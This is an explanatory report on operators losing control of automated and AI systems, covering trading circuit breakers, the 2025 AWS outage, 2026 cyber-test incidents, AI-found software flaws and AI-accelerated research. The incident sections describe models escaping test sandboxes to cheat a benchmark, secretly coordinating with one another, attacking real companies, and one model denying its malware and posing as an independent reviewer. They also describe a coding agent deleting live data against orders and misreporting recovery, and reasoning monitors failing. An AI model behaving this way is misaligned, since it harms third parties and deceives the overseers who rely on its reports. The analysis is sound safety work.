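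Kohli tested a gentler version, a brake that limited agents' combined orders to 10% of a normal day's trading once they passed 20%. Each investment platform would add up its own clients' orders, and encryption would let a regulator see the total for all platforms without seeing anyone's trades. Adding random noise to the total would further protect privacy. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference to the brake. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the brake on many extra days. The scheme works over days, so it would act too late to stop a crash like that of 2010.

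Somebody must also decide when to use the switch. An exchange can act within milliseconds but controls only its own market. A national regulator has wider authority, but traders may be able to move their orders abroad. In the US, the SEC can already suspend all share trading in an emergency if the president does not object, but not quickly. The AI company could cut off access to its model, but it cannot see the market's orders and would be deciding whether to cut off its own customers.

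A person would find it especially hard to judge whether "faulty AI models" were to blame. Investigators had months to study the 2010 crash and still disagreed about its cause. An official with two minutes to decide would know little more than that prices were falling and several callers were worried. The first stop would therefore have to rely on something a computer can measure, such as price or volume. People could then decide whether to extend it and whether to let the agents trade again.

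A halt also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a fund must pay out $10 million by the end of the day, and trading in the shares it holds stops at noon. It may have to sell bonds instead, which spreads the fall to another market. A trader who has bought one asset but not yet sold another to balance it is stuck with a bet she didn't intend. If prices are falling because of real bad news, the halt only delays the losses.

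The prospect of a halt can cause a rush to sell, as it did in China in January 2016. AI agents might make such a rush worse, because they can react sooner than people and could learn from simulated halts that it is more profitable to sell before prices reach the limit that triggers one. Keeping the limit secret would prevent them from timing their sales to it, but investors would then sell whenever they suspected that an official was about to halt trading.

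Switching off only the AI agents would leave fewer people unable to sell than halting the whole market. But if agents eventually do much of the buying as well as the selling, it would remove buyers when they were needed. A switch that stopped agents only from selling would avoid this, though the clients whose money they manage would be unable to sell those holdings. Regulators could reduce the need for any of these switches by requiring varied risk rules and slower selling while agents still manage a small enough share of the market that a mistake in these requirements would do little damage.

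## Computer systems that acted before their operators noticed

Circuit breakers work in markets because there is a price to monitor, but operators of other computer systems have to detect trouble in other ways, which can take minutes or months. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automatic record-keeping disrupted websites and apps for more than 14 hours, although engineers began working on it immediately. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' computers during tests, and one developer, Anthropic, took about seven months to discover its earliest case.

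### An empty address record

An app finds an internet service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for large services such as its database DynamoDB. The records must change as machines fail and new ones come into use, and there are too many to update by hand, so AWS automated the work. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the planner regularly produces a new plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program, the enactor, apply the plans. The copies work independently so that one can fail without stopping the others.

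Before applying a plan, an enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in use. On the night of 19 October one enactor was unusually slow. After it had made its check, a second enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow enactor then overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia with its old one, which the second enactor's clean-up deleted because it was so out of date. The record now contained no addresses, and the conflict prevented any enactor from applying another plan until people repaired the system by hand.

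A person approving each plan would probably not have prevented this. The slow enactor's plan was the newer one at the time of the check, so a reviewer would have approved it too.

The record went blank at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause and did not restore the record until 2:25 a.m., partly because some of their own tools had stopped working. For most of the first three hours, customers also could not report problems through the support site. The site had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then locked out legitimate users.

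Restoring the record did not end the outage. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, which required DynamoDB. When the database came back, so many servers were waiting that the program's attempts expired before they finished. The program then put them back in the queue, making it longer. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers needed another three hours to clear the queue by slowing new requests and restarting machines.

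That released a backlog of network settings for newly started servers. Another program tested some of these servers before their settings arrived, wrongly marked healthy ones as broken and removed them from service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m., nearly 12 hours after the original repair. The rule that multiplies the rate of harm by the response time would leave out most of this harm, because it counts harm only until somebody fixes the fault.

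For about an hour and a half, users of one Amazon data service could not log in with their usual credentials anywhere in the world, because the service relied on Amazon's systems in Virginia to look them up. The messaging app Signal had problems for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

AWS then turned off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also decided to cap how much capacity the testing program can remove at once, much as a broker limits orders. Although the engineers had lost time, they could regain control in these ways because they knew what a correct address record looked like and could still tell whether the software had produced one.

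### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They switch off the safeguards that would normally block such work to see what the model can do without them. The exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach anybody else's computers.

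On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody had ordered the attack, and OpenAI later found that the models had been helping one another through an internal message board without the company's knowledge.

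Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three intrusions among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth intrusion, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

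In all four cases Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside testing company that built the exercises, had left a connection open. Anthropic had also failed to say which systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

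| Model | Further fault in the set-up | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details in the exercise also opened the real internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The software registry removed the package within about an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one | Copied the real company's user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
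| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The run used up its budget |

Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 case did the most harm of the first three, but it was more worried by Mythos 5 because of how that model had reasoned.

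### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the set-up, arguing that the models had been wrong about where they were largely because people had misinformed them. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. It found that the models had been reckless, pursuing their task even when this could hurt someone, and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

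Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". In the same passage it concluded that the internet it was using was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies attributed 79% of it to real systems, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly done so in only about 1% of its steps. The model could read the evidence correctly, which makes the false briefing a weaker excuse.

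The researchers also replayed the run from points just before the harmful steps, changing the evidence the model saw. At one of these points, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine it had reached was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

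Reminders worked better when they were recent. When Mythos 5 was reminded to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. This suggests that instructions given at the start of a 30-hour run are an unreliable way to control it.

Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that a model had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its task. The finding is probably right about these runs, and a model that leaves a full record of its actions is much easier to investigate. A small complication is that Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise.

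A fifth case, which the September assessment left out, is a larger complication. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given several of them internet access. It found unsanctioned actions in 19 of 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. In the worst, the model tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malware, the model denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and support the denial. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the exchange in his log of accidental cyberattacks. This was concealment by any ordinary standard, although Anthropic had cleared the model of concealment elsewhere. The attempt failed, and AISI knew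 of no resulting harm.

Outside critics disagreed about what Anthropic's disclosures meant. After the July report, McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treated the problem as one of containment, which ordinary security practice could solve. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst mocked the report as a boast about Anthropic's models. That suspicion fits the September assessment poorly, because in it the company blamed its own product. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* made the more damaging point that the company had contradicted its own explanation within weeks. Anthropic conceded that it should not have used what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

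The evidence also comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which relied heavily on AI models to grade the replays. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to records and staff for its own investigation. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

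### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models, Muse Spark, had exploited a security flaw at another company during a test. Irregular had again left internet access open by mistake. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as "very brief and vague". The statement did not name the victim, and Meta did not explain to reporters what it had told the model or how long the intrusion had gone unnoticed. It promised a full account later.

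The harm is also unclear. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. Both are AI-generated summaries of the same event, so neither is enough to establish what harm occurred.

In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during exercises run by Irregular (Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model had been instructed to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but that company shared its name with a real one, and the internet connection was again open by accident. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, about two months later. According to Google, the model ended each intrusion after identifying the company as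 real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Google did not disclose the incidents until The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. Google argued that it didn't need to disclose them because the model had done no harm and had stopped. Yet developers can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, and others were using the same supplier, Irregular. Its mistakes affected tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, much as one popular AI model could mislead many investors at once. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

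The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about the Meta case that called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Such standards could at least have required someone to check the connection before each test.

More disclosures followed in the autumn, some of them about training rather than testing. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, and The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that staff could now intervene immediately to stop training if a model used the internet improperly. Before then, nobody had been watching closely enough to do so.

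### Accidents in live use

AI agents have also caused damage in ordinary work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it himself, but a more trusting user might have given up.

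The agent showed poor judgement in disobeying a clear instruction, but it was able to delete the data because Replit had given it write access to the live database while it was still developing the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which prevents an agent working in development from deleting live data even if it disobeys instructions.

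Restricting an agent's access does not help when a person carries out its advice. An engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question (Bonifield, 2026). The agent posted its own reply, and its inaccurate advice, once followed, gave employees unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody mishandled user data.

### The machine's judgement and the operators' set-up

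One way to apportion responsibility is to ask whether the failure would still have happened if one part of the case had been different. Amazon's programs followed their rules and had no judgement to improve. The fault lay in a check that people had designed to run too early.

A sealed network would have prevented all four of Anthropic's intrusions, and simpler precautions would probably have prevented some of them. When the researchers gave the internal research model a way to abandon its task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times before or during its search for another way in, so most of the blame for that case belongs to the people who supplied a broken command. Opus 4.7 touched the real company's system in about 69% of replays, but this fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice that access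 was not permitted, and to zero when the operator sent a direct message.

But the same set-up produces different results with different models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it fell short in alignment tests. It is unclear how reassuring the drop from about 80% to 30% is, because Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better through improved training or because they can tell they are being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

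The Mythos 5 case is therefore the clearest failure of judgement. The Gemini case is closer to a failure of set-up, since Google's model reportedly stopped each time. Meta has disclosed too little to classify its case. None of this excuses the operators. They run these tests because they do not yet know how a model will behave, so they have to design them for a model with poor judgement.

The main obstacle to supervision in Anthropic's cases was the number of runs, not their speed. Someone who checked once an hour would have had at least nine or ten chances to stop even the shortest run. But reading 141,006 runs at an hour each would take one person about 70 working years, so Anthropic had to use AI to search them, and its first search missed the January case.

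Automated reviewers can also rely too heavily on a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the dangerous actions. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Human investigators later spotted the error in the same text. But Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

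## Software flaws found faster than they are repaired

Some of the AI models that left their tests in 2026 used unrepaired software flaws to get out or to enter other companies' systems. People can use the same kind of model to look for such flaws, either to fix them or to break in. Even if the model does exactly what its user wants, the people responsible for the software lose control if they can't repair a flaw everywhere before attackers can use it.

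### From discovery to installation

A repair starts when somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the software's developers. The developers write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and everyone who runs the software then has to install it. An organisation that has not installed the patch is still exposed, even if it came out a year ago.

People who find a software flaw usually disclose it privately at first. By convention, they publish the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers can read about the flaw.

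Installing a patch tends to be the slowest step because so many people have to do it. One team can write a patch, but thousands of organisations may then have to find out that they use the software, check that the patch breaks nothing else and choose a time to restart their systems. For example, an Anthropic model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let a criminal convincingly imitate a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and its owner installs it.

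Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a hospital's software. The developers write a patch in 14 days and the hospital takes another 46 to test and install it, so the hospital is safe after 60 days. If attackers find the flaw independently after 40 days, the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI helps them find it after five days, the hospital is exposed for 55. AI might also help the developers finish the patch in four days, but the hospital would still be exposed for 45 days, more than twice as long as before AI. To reduce that to 20 days, the hospital would have to test and install the patch in 21 days instead of 46.

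Faster discovery can also prevent exposure altogether, if developers find the flaw before they release the software.

### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

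By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It published figures for each stage of that work.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model reported | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
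| People had confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| People had confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that maintainers had agreed to receive unchecked. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days, and it may have missed some that maintainers did not announce. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many worthless AI-generated reports from other people. The figures do not show how many users had installed the 75 patches.

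Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, though these were not necessarily as serious. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic planned to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches, where help appears to be most needed based on the figures.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats exploiting a flaw and finding one as separate skills. The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*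 also describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

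Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in searching were probably fewer false alarms and more accurate assessment of which flaws mattered. These are valuable when the people who check reports are the bottleneck. Repeated searches may also leave little for the next model to find, which would favour defenders in the long run, but the curl result is weak evidence for this because it comes from one unusually well-tested project.

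The defenders' head start lasted about two months, roughly as long as the hospital in the example needed to deal with one flaw. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By then Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

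### Two flaws in PHP

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In autumn 2026 security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws to its developers. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reports in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

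A patch for PHP protects a website only after the server's operator installs it. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others also temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The limits inconvenienced visitors and repaired nothing, but they gave staff time, a little like a circuit breaker in a stock market.

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Some attackers therefore had a working method within five days of the patch. The lack of reported mass attacks is encouraging, although victims may take months to notice that somebody has copied their data. It is also hard to tell whether the precautions prevented a disaster or the danger was smaller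 than people feared.

### The autumn attacks

More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that only months remained to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of them sell AI or security products, but government agencies soon described the same danger.

On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

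Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

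The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is probably true, but many organisations had years to adopt that practice and did not. They escaped harm partly because attackers had limited time to search for weaknesses, and AI has eased that limit. The autumn attackers seem to have gained more from these old mistakes than from the thousands of flaws that AI had discovered.

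Japan's figures rose even more sharply. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many are thought to involve AI, but it is not clear from the number of reports how many. The PHP flaws are unlikely to explain the rise, because the reports came in before the fixes of 21 October.

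On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The agency had earlier linked one of the automated tools to criminals and state-sponsored groups.

The judgement that AI adds only speed may soon be out of date. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The hospital in the example took 46 days to patch, but the agency advised organisations to patch within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

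### Whether speed favours attackers or defenders

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes do defenders more harm. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's computer can move on to another target, but if a hospital's agent wrongly shuts down its patient records, doctors cannot work. The hospital therefore has more reason than the attacker to keep a person in the loop.

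Defenders have advantages too. They can search their code for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. Once they fix a flaw and everyone installs the patch, no attacker can use it again, whereas attackers have to break into each victim separately. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software far more secure eventually, but considers the interim dangerous because discovery is fast and patching is slow. The company sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in the optimistic half of that forecast, but the argument is sound as long as people install the patches.

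Speed therefore seems to help defenders when one organisation can find a flaw, fix it and update every copy, as a browser maker nearly can, but to help attackers when the repair depends on thousands of unconnected people. The events of autumn 2026 mostly fit the latter pattern.

Automatic updates would remove much of the delay, but also the tests that organisations run before installing a patch. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Updating a few machines first, and the rest only if those keep working, is slower but would limit the damage from such a mistake.

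### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Some flaws are in the mathematics that software relies on. Encryption scrambles a message using a calculation that would take far too long to reverse without the key. If somebody finds a shortcut, every product that uses the method becomes weaker, however carefully its developers wrote it. Fixing the flaw means replacing the method everywhere, which can take years. Governments and companies had already begun moving to "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

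On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" this move. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the passage where the agency revealed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. British officials confirmed such a discovery but saw no immediate threat.

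Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both would move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years as planned. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

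OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected methods or publish their own. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that they also did not explain whether the weaknesses only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break a method completely. Rumours spread that the encryption behind online banking had been broken, and cryptocurrency prices were unsettled. The secrecy probably harmed defenders less than it seems, because the advice to adopt the new standards would be the same whichever method was weak. But outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat.

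The announcement is also easy to confuse with research Anthropic had published on 30 November, which found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods. One of them, ML-KEM, is among the methods organisations are now adopting. Exploiting these weaknesses would require an enormous quantum computer that nobody has, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM.

Even replacing the encryption quickly would be too late to protect some secrets. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. If they copied a medical record in 2025, stronger encryption in 2027 will not protect that copy.

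The NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this to people who spoke to The New York Times. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. In VandeHei's account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA has since disputed the reports and denied that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

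Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing cryptography research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She wants researchers to be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but to keep looking. People trust a method because experts have tried for decades to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

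In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already changing its cryptographic standards. That month, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No working system used HAWK yet, so designers can still fix or reject it without anyone having to replace anything.

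Goldwasser's argument is strongest against a long pause. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third may well do so, and without the first two's warning few organisations would be hurrying to replace the old methods. But she does not show that a short pause would be useless. If the leading companies are even a year ahead of their rivals, a year without new findings to steal would give defenders more time to replace those methods, though the pause would help only if they used that time.

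## AI companies that use AI to build AI

The companies whose models found those weaknesses in encryption also use AI to write software, run experiments and build their next models. If this makes AI improve much faster, the people in charge will have to keep up with models that arrive at shorter and shorter intervals and are each harder to understand than the last.

### From Good's argument to recursive self-improvement

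In 1965, I. J. Good imagined a machine that was better than people at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

How fast this would happen depends on whether improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. If every improvement is equally hard, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks, and even an endless series would fit into two years. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress doesn't speed up. In the fast scenario, a six-week safety test would last as long as the fourth round of research, and from then on each new model would have a successor before its test results came in.

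AI companies call this process recursive self-improvement, but they define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that Anthropic has not reached that point. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, used the term more loosely in a November interview, calling it a major factor in the lab's recent gains. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the approach involves AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Self-improvement in this looser sense is already routine at the leading companies, but only the strict version would make people unnecessary to the work.

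### The bottleneck formula

Speeding up part of a job helps less than one might expect, because the rest of the job still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If AI takes over half of a 100-day research project and does it ten times faster, that half shrinks from 50 days to five. The other 50 days remain, so the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI takes over 90% of the project, the work takes 19 days, nine for the AI's part and ten for the rest, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could not speed up the first project more than twofold or the second more than tenfold.

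The bottleneck disappears only when p reaches 1, and then the whole project runs s times faster. The last few per cent make the most difference, since raising p from 90% to 99% lifts the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. A company could therefore automate most of its research, see fairly modest gains for years, and then speed up suddenly. But replacing every researcher would not bring p to 1, because experiments also take computer time, which stays in the slow part unless AI finds a way to shorten the experiments or the company buys more chips.

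The formula also implies that as AI speeds up the rest of the work, dropping human review saves a larger share of the remaining time. Suppose people spent five of the original 100 days checking the work. Skipping the checks would have shortened the project by 5%. Once AI has cut the project to 19 days, skipping the same five days shortens it by 26%. This gives a company that fears its rivals a stronger incentive to drop the checks.

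### What the companies measured

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

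Hours are a poor guide to results, so OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, also estimated how often agents succeeded. In October, they completed unaided an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher was by then using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the figure for mid-August.

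Using 46% as p in the formula would be a mistake because it is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably don't delegate many of the tasks they expect an agent to fail. The figure also excludes the time people spend finding out which attempts failed.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

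Kwa (2026), an essay by a METR researcher with whom some colleagues disagree, estimates how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. Suppose coding used to be half of a researcher's job. If the extra code can partly replace other work, for example by letting her try ten versions of an idea instead of reasoning out which is best, a standard economic model puts the value of her work at about 2.8 times what it was, the square root of eight. The bottleneck formula gives only 1.8, because it assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. All the essay's models put the gain above two, provided that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. That is a big assumption, and if half of the new lines are padding, the 2.8 falls to 2. Doubling a researcher's productivity also does not double the pace at which models improve, because she still has to wait for computing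 power.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Both can be true because code counts as the AI's work even if an engineer told it what to write and had it make revisions. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, although the new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

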